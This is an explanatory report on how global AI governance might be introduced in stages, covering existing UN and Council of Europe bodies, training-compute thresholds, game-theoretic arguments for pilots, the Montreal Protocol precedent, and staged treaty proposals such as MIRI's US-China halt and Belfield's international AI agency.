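# Introducing global AI governance in stages: pilots, timetables and enforcement against powerful states and companies

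## What would an international AI regime do, and what exists already?

International AI governance is the attempt by states to manage artificial intelligence through common rules and institutions. In international relations, a *regime* is all the rules, institutions and procedures by which states govern one subject together, with or without a treaty. Civil aviation and nuclear energy each have a regime. AI has some early pieces of one: a UN scientific panel, a yearly UN meeting, a European convention, a series of summits and many voluntary principles.

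Many who want binding international rules would introduce them in stages. Governments would begin with transparency and pilots (limited trials of a rule, test or inspection method) and move on to binding limits and inspections later. But the later stages may never come, and if they do, it is far from clear who could enforce them against the United States, China and the few companies that build the most capable models.

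### The jobs of a regime

In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an agency for "superintelligence" modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed the idea. Less than a year later the search for a single agency had faded, according to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Carnegie instead expected a "regime complex", a collection of overlapping bodies with different members and no authority over one another.

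Part of the reason is that the jobs a regime might do differ so much. The mildest is sharing information, so that governments at least argue from the same facts, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate. Setting standards goes further, for example by agreeing which tests a developer must run before releasing a model. *Verification* means finding out whether a party is keeping its commitments. *Enforcement* means imposing consequences on a party that breaks them, or physically preventing the breach. A regime can also distribute benefits, which in AI mostly means helping poorer countries get computing power, models and skills.

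*International AI Institutions*, a review by the legal research group the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 49 proposals for new bodies into seven models, including joint research and emergency response. Carnegie lists four functions and places deterring and responding to dangerous uses of AI under collective security. The distinction between verification and enforcement is the most useful one for judging staged plans, because either can fail while the other works. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's declaration of its plutonium did not match their samples, and in 1993 the agency reported the breach to the UN Security Council. North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, so enforcement failed even though verification had worked. Conversely, a coalition might hold a powerful sanction, such as cutting off a country's supply of chips, but have no way of knowing when to use it.

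### What "binding" means

A treaty legally binds the states that ratify it. *Soft law* consists of commitments that states or companies publish and that others expect them to keep, without a legal duty to do so. Examples include the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries issued in 2023 and the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted in 2021. Soft law is vaguer and harder to enforce than binding law, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that it can still carry force, and that a norm-setting body can issue it while treaty talks are stuck. Carnegie thought treaties would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term and expected progress to start with declarations. A *framework convention* is a middle option, a treaty that sets general aims and a decision procedure and leaves the detailed duties to later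 protocols.

Many treaties have no inspectors or penalties, so a state that breaks one acts unlawfully but faces no consequences. Treaties also bind states, and cover a company only when its own government passes and applies a national law. A treaty would therefore depend on the US government to regulate OpenAI and on the Chinese government to regulate DeepSeek, one of the leading Chinese laboratories.

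### Why proposals aim at frontier AI and at training compute

Most proposals for strict rules apply only to *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and to the *frontier developers* who train them. Regulators usually identify these models and developers by *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

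As a rule of thumb, training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ FLOP to train. An Nvidia H100, a standard recent AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in practice achieves perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, 10²⁶ FLOP takes some 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days and drawing around 40 megawatts. A project of that size needs a building, a power contract and a chip supplier, all of which outsiders can find, whereas a clever algorithm leaves no such evidence.

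Outsiders can also estimate a system's training compute when its developer withholds other details. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

Several governments have settled near the same threshold for training compute. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, puts the reference point in South Korea's AI law at roughly 10²⁶ FLOP and finds a special tier near that mark in a Chinese standards framework. A bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress aims at a comparable threshold. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank whose report the commentary presents, wants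 an international band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, together with a test of what the model can do. The test matters because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. The threshold also excludes the compute that a developer uses to run a model after training. It can help a regulator decide whom to look at first, but it is a poor measure of danger.

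The filter is attractive because it applies to so few parties. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia chips supply over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of that capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Governments have largely dropped out as owners. Industry's share of AI supercomputing rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

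AI computing power is just as concentrated by country. That study placed about 75% of AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15% in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, from October 2026, that 72% of all AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The two studies measure different things, since the first locates large supercomputers and the second follows chips through customs records. The figure for China is less certain than the one for the United States. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunication agency, ITU, cites Oxford researchers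 who found data centres for advanced AI in only 32 countries.

Models are less concentrated than chips. Stanford HAI counted 59 notable models from American organisations in 2025 and 35 from Chinese ones, with industry producing over 90% of the world total. The comparison is rough because "notable" is a wider class than "frontier". But China produced more than half as many notable models as the United States with roughly a seventh of the compute, which is a reason for caution about treating control of chips as control of AI.

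An inspectorate under an international AI regime would have only a few sites and companies to watch, but those companies would also be the best placed to refuse it entry.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create the two bodies with the widest membership. Their founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both to civilian AI.

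The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality; the panel has two American and two Chinese members. Each year it must produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of existing research. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. Its central warning was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also warned that governments need evidence in order to act, but clear evidence may come too late. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies, saying that this would politicise the panel's work.

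The resolution does not entitle the panel to test models, enter data centres or demand documents from companies. This hampers even the modest job of sharing information. Some researchers cited by the Institute for Law & AI had doubted that the IPCC was a good template for such a panel, because climate scientists have rich data while researchers who study digital technologies often cannot get access to the data they need.

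The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting of up to two days a year. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) describe it as a place where governments, companies and scientists exchange views but do not negotiate or draft treaties. They add that the UN gave the Dialogue no new money from the regular budget. Its formal product is a summary by the two co-chairs.

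The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. The United States took part at working level. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US speaker, an adviser from the White House science office, stressed adoption and economic growth. It also reports that the consultations before the session drew over 1,500 written submissions, and that only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

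The outcome leans towards the governments' ranking. According to the abstract from the UN's digital office, UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence" in four areas:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
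- Human rights, and the protection of children above all, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to meet.

None of the four deals with limits on frontier AI, testing before release or inspections, which is unsurprising after one two-day meeting. Tanner and colleagues summarise a later expert forum where some participants called Geneva the first genuine chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and the path forward unclear.

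The Dialogue's next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs will hold consultations among governments on "common understandings", which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The General Assembly may decide at that review whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The Dialogue has a mandate for only this one further session, so a plan to use it as the first stage of a stricter regime depends on the Assembly renewing it and then allowing it to negotiate.

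### The Council of Europe convention and the summits

One treaty on AI in general exists. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day. China did not take part in drafting it. Signing does not bind a state to the convention's duties. The convention enters into force, for the states that have ratified it, about three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of those five must be by Council of Europe members.

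Even states that ratify the convention take on only general duties. They must keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each party may either apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Parties report to a conference of all the parties, which can hold discussions and make recommendations but cannot impose fines. The convention sets no compute threshold and does not provide for inspections of training runs, so the fact that it is binding is little evidence that it constrains frontier AI.

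The summits have dealt more directly with the most advanced AI, but only through soft law. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including China, agreed to commission an expert report on the state of the science. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. But at the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing declaration. At the summit in India in February 2026, Guterres said that AI's future could not be left to a few wealthy countries or billionaires, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). No treaty underpins the summits, and they have no power to penalise a company or government that breaks a promise.

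The two leading states, China and the United States, have each gathered partners for an international AI arrangement, but neither arrangement provides a way to inspect or restrain its own sponsor. By August 2026, Tanner and colleagues report, 29 countries had signed the agreement for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which has no Western members. The American-led Pax Silica, a non-binding arrangement on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals, had 24 signatories.

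### What is missing

As of December 2026, no international body can compel the United States, China or a frontier developer to do anything about advanced AI. Binding rules for companies come from national and regional law, such as the EU's AI Act.

In its 2026 assessment, Chatham House, the London policy institute, calls binding international coordination "difficult, if not impossible" under current conditions. It argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI industry by international agreement, since it can regulate at home if it wants to, and that China cannot accept verification that would give third parties access to confidential training processes and model weights (the files of parameters that make up a trained model). The argument about the United States is somewhat too broad, because US law does not bind Chinese laboratories, and rivals have usually come to arms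 control because they wanted to restrain each other. The objection about China concerns the method of verification, and would weaken if inspectors could check a commitment without seeing the weights.

The GCSP commentary is more hopeful. It finds that the major powers worry about the same short list of dangers, including AI-assisted cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, and notes that aviation and nuclear safety also began with narrow, practical measures. But its evidence is mostly national laws, drafts and voluntary frameworks, and shared worries do not mean that governments have agreed to let one another carry out inspections. Chatham House expects that a durable system may emerge only in response to a crisis, when the political harm from inaction clearly outweighs the drawbacks of coordination. Negotiators would then have to work with whatever rules and inspection methods someone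 had already tried.

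## Why introduce the rules in stages?

If governments wrote binding limits on frontier AI now, they would have to decide which tests reveal a dangerous model, how much training compute should bring a developer under the rules, and what an inspector could check without learning trade secrets. Nobody can answer these questions well yet. The simplest argument for stages is that governments can use pilots to answer some of them while mistakes still do little damage. Supporters also hope that early stages will show which partners keep their word, and that a small group can agree on terms that a large one would refuse.

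### Learning before committing

States often handle uncertainty by signing agreements for a limited term. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, Koremenos (2001) formally models states that do not know how an agreement will divide its gains but learn this through experience. In the model, the more uncertain states are, the more willing they are to limit the agreement's duration and plan to renegotiate. About half of international security treaties have a time limit, five years on average, according to figures from Koremenos that Onderco cites in *Networked Nonproliferation*.

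The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, originally had a time limit. The first American draft would have lasted indefinitely, and European governments objected. As Onderco recounts, a German planning official feared that the treaty would stop German industry from keeping up with modern technology. The Swiss thought a permanent commitment "hardly conceivable" in a field that was developing so quickly and unpredictably. Italy proposed a fixed term with an easy exit. The Soviet Union rejected the exit, and the negotiators settled on 25 years, after which a conference would decide by majority how long to extend the treaty. By 1995 America's European allies had dropped their objections, partly because Washington had given them military assistance and security guarantees. The parties made the treaty permanent that year.

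The Swiss objection fits AI at least as well as it fitted nuclear technology. But the NPT's duties applied in full from the first day; only their duration was provisional. States unsure about AI could likewise accept strict rules now and let them expire, instead of starting with weak rules and strengthening them.

A short first term can also make the negotiation easier. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modelled cooperation as two linked phases. States first bargain over which deal to adopt, and then enforce it by threatening to retaliate against cheats. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, the threat deters cheating more effectively. But the terms will also last longer, so each state has more reason to hold out for better ones, which may delay or prevent agreement. States have little reason to hold out over a two-year pilot, unless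 they expect its terms to carry over into the permanent regime. In that case, they will bargain as hard over the pilot as they would have over the treaty.

### What a pilot reveals about a partner

The argument from trust comes largely from game theory. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, modelled a long-term partnership in which neither side knows whether the other is trustworthy. The partners decide together how much to put at stake, and each can cooperate or betray the other over time. In the outcome he studied, they start with small stakes. Watson found in a companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, that two trustworthy partners can cooperate by starting small, however pessimistic they are about each other at first.

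When rules are introduced in stages, a party with nothing to gain from lasting cooperation may cheat early, when little is at stake. Watson gives the example of arms reduction, where countries usually proceed in phases rather than quickly making one huge agreement, because a country that disarmed while the other cheated would face disaster.

Suppose a state believes there is a 60% chance that its partner is trustworthy. The state gains 10 from a full agreement if the partner is trustworthy and loses 30 if not. It could sign the full agreement at once, or first run a pilot at one-tenth of the stakes and end the deal if the partner cheats.

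| Plan | Trustworthy partner (0.6) | Untrustworthy partner (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agreement at once | +10 | −30 | −6 |
| Pilot first, and an untrustworthy partner cheats in it | 1 + 10 = +11 | −3 | +5.4 |
| Pilot first, and an untrustworthy partner cheats only afterwards | 1 + 10 = +11 | 1 − 30 = −29 | −5 |

Starting with a pilot turns the state's expected loss into an expected gain, but only if an untrustworthy partner cheats at the first opportunity. If that partner complies during the pilot and cheats afterwards, the state does almost as badly as if it had signed the full agreement at once.

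A pilot therefore screens out untrustworthy partners only if its stakes are high enough to tempt them to cheat, which also makes it less safe. In this example, the full agreement is worth signing only when the state's trust exceeds 75%, the level at which the expected gain (0.75 × 10) equals the expected loss (0.25 × 30). A clean pilot raises trust from 60% to above that level only if more than half of untrustworthy partners would have cheated in it. But if an untrustworthy partner can take ten times as much by waiting for the full agreement, it will wait unless it is impatient or sees less than about a one-in-ten chance of reaching that agreement.

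*Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016) examined how small the first step should be. Pairs of volunteers at the University of Wisconsin played the prisoner's dilemma twice. In this game each player earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if neither cheats. A player could keep some tokens or give the partner three times as many, and the experiment varied how much of the total was at stake in the first round. Pairs earned the most overall when about a third of it was. If the first round is worth much less than that, cooperating in it reveals little about a player's intentions, because even a player who plans to cheat later loses little by cooperating.

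In some sessions the players proposed the split themselves. Early on, 61% of them put more at stake in the first round than in the second, but by the end 54% were starting small. Over the last ten games, these pairs earned about 10% more than pairs whose split a computer had drawn at random. So partners may learn from each other's choice of a first step as well as from what happens in it.

The size of each step matters too. In laboratory games where a joint project pays only if everyone contributes, groups do best when the stakes rise in small increments. They lose much of that benefit if the stakes jump suddenly after a long low-stakes period. A plan that relied on voluntary reporting for several years and then imposed full limits on training would resemble that jump.

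Games played for tokens can't show how large an AI pilot should be, but these results are a reason not to make it too easy. Developers have nothing to hide in a pilot that requires only documents they already publish, so good behaviour in it is weak evidence of how they will behave later. Requiring them to give outsiders access to an unreleased model would be a harder test.

### Breadth against depth

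A regime can also grow by adding members. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, studied the standards for admitting states, the order in which they join and how quickly they do so. They concluded that large organisations tend to reach deeper cooperation if they start with few members.

If eleven states, ranked from the one that wants the strictest limits to the one that wants the loosest, set a single rule by majority vote, the rule ends up where the sixth state wants it. If only the first five are members, it ends up where the third wants it, which is much stricter. The states that want strict limits should therefore begin alone and admit others as they become willing.

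Gilligan (2004) replied in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments depends on every member having the same level of duty. If a treaty can set a different level for each member, a reluctant state does not dilute anyone else's commitment, and excluding it only loses its own contribution. One of his examples is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which did not hold all members to the same level of pollution. It came into force with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of world consumption of the main ozone-damaging chemicals.

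An AI regime could contain both duties that are the same for every member and duties that differ by country. A ceiling on training compute would apply to everyone, so each reluctant member would push it up. Reporting, inspection and funding could differ by country. For example, a state without any frontier developer might have to report its large data centres, while the United States and China accepted inspectors. The case for a small founding group is therefore strong for common limits but weak for most other duties.

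Even for common limits, a small group has to include the leading AI states. A group without the United States would leave out most of the world's AI compute, however strict its rules.

### How a framework convention works

A framework convention lets many states join with light duties at first and take on stricter ones later. According to *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, such a treaty normally has at least three kinds of clause. The first sets the objectives. The second sets general duties, such as to "take measures" or develop policies, which are vague but binding. The third creates permanent bodies, usually a regular conference of the parties and a secretariat. The conference then negotiates protocols with specific duties, and in most cases only parties to the convention may join them.

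This design lets governments sign while they still disagree about numbers. It also encourages them to sign early, because members get a seat in later negotiations. But those negotiations may produce little. Villalobos and Maas warn that a framework convention on AI could prove ineffective, "like many framework conventions before it". They prefer a hybrid that has a wide scope and, from the start, sets specific duties on the issues where states already agree. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste took this form, setting detailed rules for transporting waste and leaving the dispute over liability to a later protocol.

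The UN climate convention of 1992 has a mixed record. Its parties later adopted the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. The UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft that negotiators circulated at the annual climate conference in November, puts expected warming at around 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their current plans, down from more than 4°C in some projections made before the Paris Agreement. Cheaper renewable energy probably explains part of the fall. The draft also projects that warming will exceed 1.5°C, the limit that the parties had promised to pursue.

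### The Montreal Protocol

The strongest precedent for introducing rules in stages is the protection of the ozone layer. In 1985 states adopted the Vienna Convention, which calls on parties to share research, data and observations, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the ozone treaties. The convention set no limits on any chemical.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol only two years after scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* recounts that industrialised countries agreed to freeze their production and use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and then halve them by 2000. CFCs were common in refrigerators and spray cans. The countries also agreed to freeze three halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

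Halving CFCs would not have been enough to save the ozone layer, so the parties to the Montreal Protocol needed a way to tighten its rules. The protocol required them to review its controls at least every four years from 1990. For chemicals already on the list, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the parties' consumption could order faster cuts. These decisions bound every party without further ratification, which was required only for amendments that added new chemicals or changed other parts of the treaty.

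The parties used both routes. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrialised countries to 1996. According to the timeline in the Multilateral Fund's *The challenge*, an amendment covered another chemical in 1999, and the parties sped up the timetable for HCFCs, the transitional substitutes for CFCs, in 2007. In 2016 the Kigali Amendment added 18 hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), later substitutes that do not deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate.

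The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to meet each obligation, during which they could increase their use of the controlled chemicals. Their freeze on CFCs began in 1999, and edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs* explains that a Multilateral Fund was by then helping them to pay for the change. They then had to cut CFC consumption by 50% by 2005 and 85% by 2007. The fund has supported more than 8,600 projects worth over $3.9 billion, including factory conversions and training, according to UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol*. It also helped to set up and run national ozone offices in 143 countries, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Success in the making* (2012) reports. The grace period thus gave poorer countries time to build the capacity to comply, and the fund provided much of the support they needed to do so.

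Funding the later stages remains difficult. The protocol's expert panel estimated needs of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the talks. In November 2026 the parties approved $695 million for the fund, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

The protocol also put countries that stayed outside at a disadvantage in trade. The original text, printed in East Germany's official gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989), required each party to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. From 1993, developing-country parties could no longer export the chemicals to non-parties. Other parties could, but a change in the accounting discouraged it. A country's consumption normally equalled its production plus imports minus exports,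 but it could no longer subtract exports to non-parties, so every tonne it sold to them counted against its own allowance.

World consumption of ozone-depleting substances fell from 1.3 million tons in 1986 to 86,000 in 2006 and 22,000 in 2016, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Most parties met most of their targets well ahead of schedule, and the treaty now has 198 parties. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties met their first targets in the newest stage, which covers HFCs, and that world HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023.

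### Why ozone was an easier problem

As UNDP's *Message for World Ozone Day 2025* (2025) notes, chemical producers developed better alternatives to CFCs, so a company could give up CFCs and still sell refrigerants. A frontier AI developer has no comparable substitute to sell, because the capability that worries regulators is often the same one that customers want.

The Montreal Protocol's phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals also had large and fairly clear benefits. The Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development, which campaigns for fast climate action, credits it with preventing hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer and cataracts in the United States alone. The institute's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) projects that the ozone layer will recover by 2066. CFCs gave no country a military advantage. With AI, by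 contrast, governments disagree about how large the worst dangers are, and many believe that restraint would reduce their economic growth and military strength.

The chemicals were also easier to measure. A tonne of a given CFC did the same damage in 1999 as in 1987, so a limit in tonnes kept its meaning. A fixed limit in FLOP allows more capable AI models as algorithms improve.

The trade limits may be the hardest part of the Montreal Protocol to copy. They worked because the main producers and consumers of CFCs were in the treaty from the beginning, and outsiders depended on them more than the reverse. In AI, the United States and its partners control most of the chip supply, so a similar trade ban might put pressure on almost anyone except the United States. But these differences mostly affect whether powerful states would join an AI treaty at all. Negotiators could still copy the protocol's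 procedure for tightening the rules.

### The case against stages, and the replies

Critics' first objection is that AI moves faster than treaties. The Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989, nearly four years after states adopted the Vienna Convention, which was quick by diplomatic standards. The period from the release of ChatGPT to December 2026 is only slightly longer. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations, former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio compares AI to a steep curve and society's capacity to absorb change to a gentle slope. But she also proposes a kind of staged regime, a "living" agreement that technical and political bodies would keep strengthening.

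Defenders of stages can answer that a single comprehensive treaty would take even longer to negotiate, and that a procedure like the Montreal Protocol's would let members update outdated thresholds without ratifying them again. This defence is less convincing if dangerous systems arrive within a few years, because only the first stage would be in force by then. The first stage would therefore have to include the most urgent protections, even if they are also the most contentious.

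A weak first step may also become permanent. Once governments have signed an agreement, public pressure on them drops, and companies that have adapted to mild rules will defend them. Villalobos and Maas find that the Council of Europe's AI convention mostly repeats existing international obligations, yet a government could cite the convention as proof that it has acted.

Montreal's parties avoided this trap with scheduled reviews and majority decisions. Another option is a time limit like the NPT's, which requires members to decide what to do before the treaty expires. A first stage could also state that stricter rules will take effect on a certain date unless members vote to stop them. But governments understand what such clauses mean. On Fearon's logic, the more certain the second stage looks, the harder they will bargain over the first, so starting small loses much of its ease.

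The objection about delay is harder to answer. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, whereas a government can close a CFC factory. Palacio notes that proliferation is easy once capabilities are encoded in software. Chips spread too, as smuggling into China shows. Each year of pilots would leave inspectors with more hardware to trace and more organisations to watch.

The best reply to concerns about delay is to start with the steps that delay would ruin. In the first stage, governments could register new AI chips and protect the weights of the most capable models, then debate limits on training later. A register that starts in 2027 would miss every chip sold before then, but it would cover a growing share of the chips in use as old ones wear out. It would not stop know-how from spreading when researchers change jobs.

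Stages can help only if both rivals prefer mutual restraint to a race. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If they are right, mistrust is a large part of what prevents an agreement, and well-designed pilots could reduce it. But if either government would still choose to race when it fully trusted the other to hold back, a successful pilot would not change its mind.

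## What stages have been proposed, and what would trigger each one?

Most plans for a staged regime describe in detail what states and companies would have to do at each stage, but are much vaguer about the *trigger*, the date, event or measured condition that starts the next stage. If the trigger is vague, a government that likes the first stage but dislikes the second can sign up and then insist that it is too early to move on.

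### A halt led by the United States and China

The strictest detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group. Its researchers fear that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty of fifteen articles. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely, which could take decades.

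An Executive Council would govern the treaty. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could act only when both agreed. A technical body under the Council would coordinate monitoring and propose rule changes, which either government could veto. Other states could join the treaty without getting a seat on the Council. Surprise inspections would also require consensus, so either government could block one on its own soil. Both would therefore keep using their own intelligence services to watch each other.

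The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP starts, the developer must show the technical body its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. Smaller runs need no permission. The draft also bans further training of an existing model if that training uses more than 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, and anyone can download many of them.

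These limits are low. The ban begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP that several governments use as a reference point. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times as much compute as the ban would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models from the same amount of compute.

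The draft would also require states, within 120 days, to bring every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s could still pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in about a week, but would take about two years to reach the banned scale of 10²⁴.

An appendix describes six stages, without dates, by which the world might reach that treaty. The researchers present them as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

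In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration ruling out some uses of AI and promising not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, financial systems or elections. Both governments start to track chips, disclose some of what they find and pay for research on verification. The second stage adds confidential exchanges. Each year the two governments tell each other the purpose, hardware and data centre locations of their most consequential AI systems, but not the weights or algorithms. They also give notice of training runs and deployments above an agreed size. Other countries can begin to report voluntarily in the same format.

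In the third stage, the two governments negotiate the binding limits and test ways to check what chips are doing. The whole treaty takes effect in the fourth stage. In the fifth, researchers use the halt to work on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, while governments prepare for economic upheaval, misuse and concentrations of power. The world builds superintelligence only in the sixth stage, once it has solved these problems.

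The step from the third stage to the fourth is by far the largest. Until then, no developer has to give up a training run. In the fourth stage, the training ban, the relocation of chips and a ban on some AI research all begin together. This kind of sudden increase in stakes damaged cooperation in laboratory games.

The appendix does not specify what would trigger this step. Scher and colleagues expect governments to take stronger measures as their political will grows, so the trigger is in effect a change of mind in Washington and Beijing. They are more specific about how the halt would end. Conditions might include a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, wide agreement that the methods work, and a development project under global monitoring. Either government could keep the halt in place by refusing to lift it. The other could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but would have to surrender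 or disable its large chip clusters as it left.

MIRI's researchers warn that delay makes secret facilities more likely, yet their first three stages could take years. They justify this gradual approach by arguing that no government would accept the full treaty today and that arms control has usually begun with transparency. Relocating chips in stages raises a similar problem. Inspectors could deal with data centres above 100,000 H100s in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty, but this would give owners of smaller clusters more time to hide them.

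*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, starts with prohibition. In the first stage, governments would immediately adopt national measures meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, international institutions would keep the prohibition from collapsing under rivalry between states. Developing powerful AI under human control would come last. This order provides some protection before any treaty exists, but the first countries to act would restrain their own developers with no assurance that other countries would restrain theirs.

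### An agency that grows out of testing

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, started from work that governments were already doing. He proposed an International AI Agency that would promote frontier AI as well as supervise it, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. The agency would check that developers followed common safety and security rules, but would not try to stop frontier development.

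The path to the agency has five phases:

1. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, evaluate the generation of models that includes GPT-5. Belfield expected this to happen during 2025.
2. The institutes form a network, share data and test models together.
3. Governments use the AI summits to agree on levels of risk and on the safeguards that each level requires.
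4. Monitoring begins with simple checks, such as whether companies have published the safety policies they promised and are following them. Trials of remote monitoring come later.
5. Inspectors hold trial audits of the largest data centres, where they examine randomly chosen chips or racks for signs that someone has tampered with the monitoring.

Each phase supplies what the next one needs. Joint testing shows where the institutes' methods differ, which gives governments something to standardise. The resulting standard then gives inspectors something to check. No government has to accept a large loss at once. But the plan has no deadline after the first phase, and it can stall wherever governments lose interest. The third phase relied on the summits, where American and British support had weakened by the 2025 Paris meeting. Belfield himself thought these institutions might take years or decades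 to build. The IAEA existed for more than a decade before states agreed on its model inspection agreement.

To give countries a reason to join, he added a Secure Chips Agreement in four phases. Members would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its movements in a registry, which could start with reports from six companies. They would then hold the last recorded owner responsible for any missing chip and carry out random audits. Next they would require security features inside the chips, such as a way to verify location. In the last phase, they would refuse to sell large quantities of advanced chips to any country that did not meet the agency's standards.

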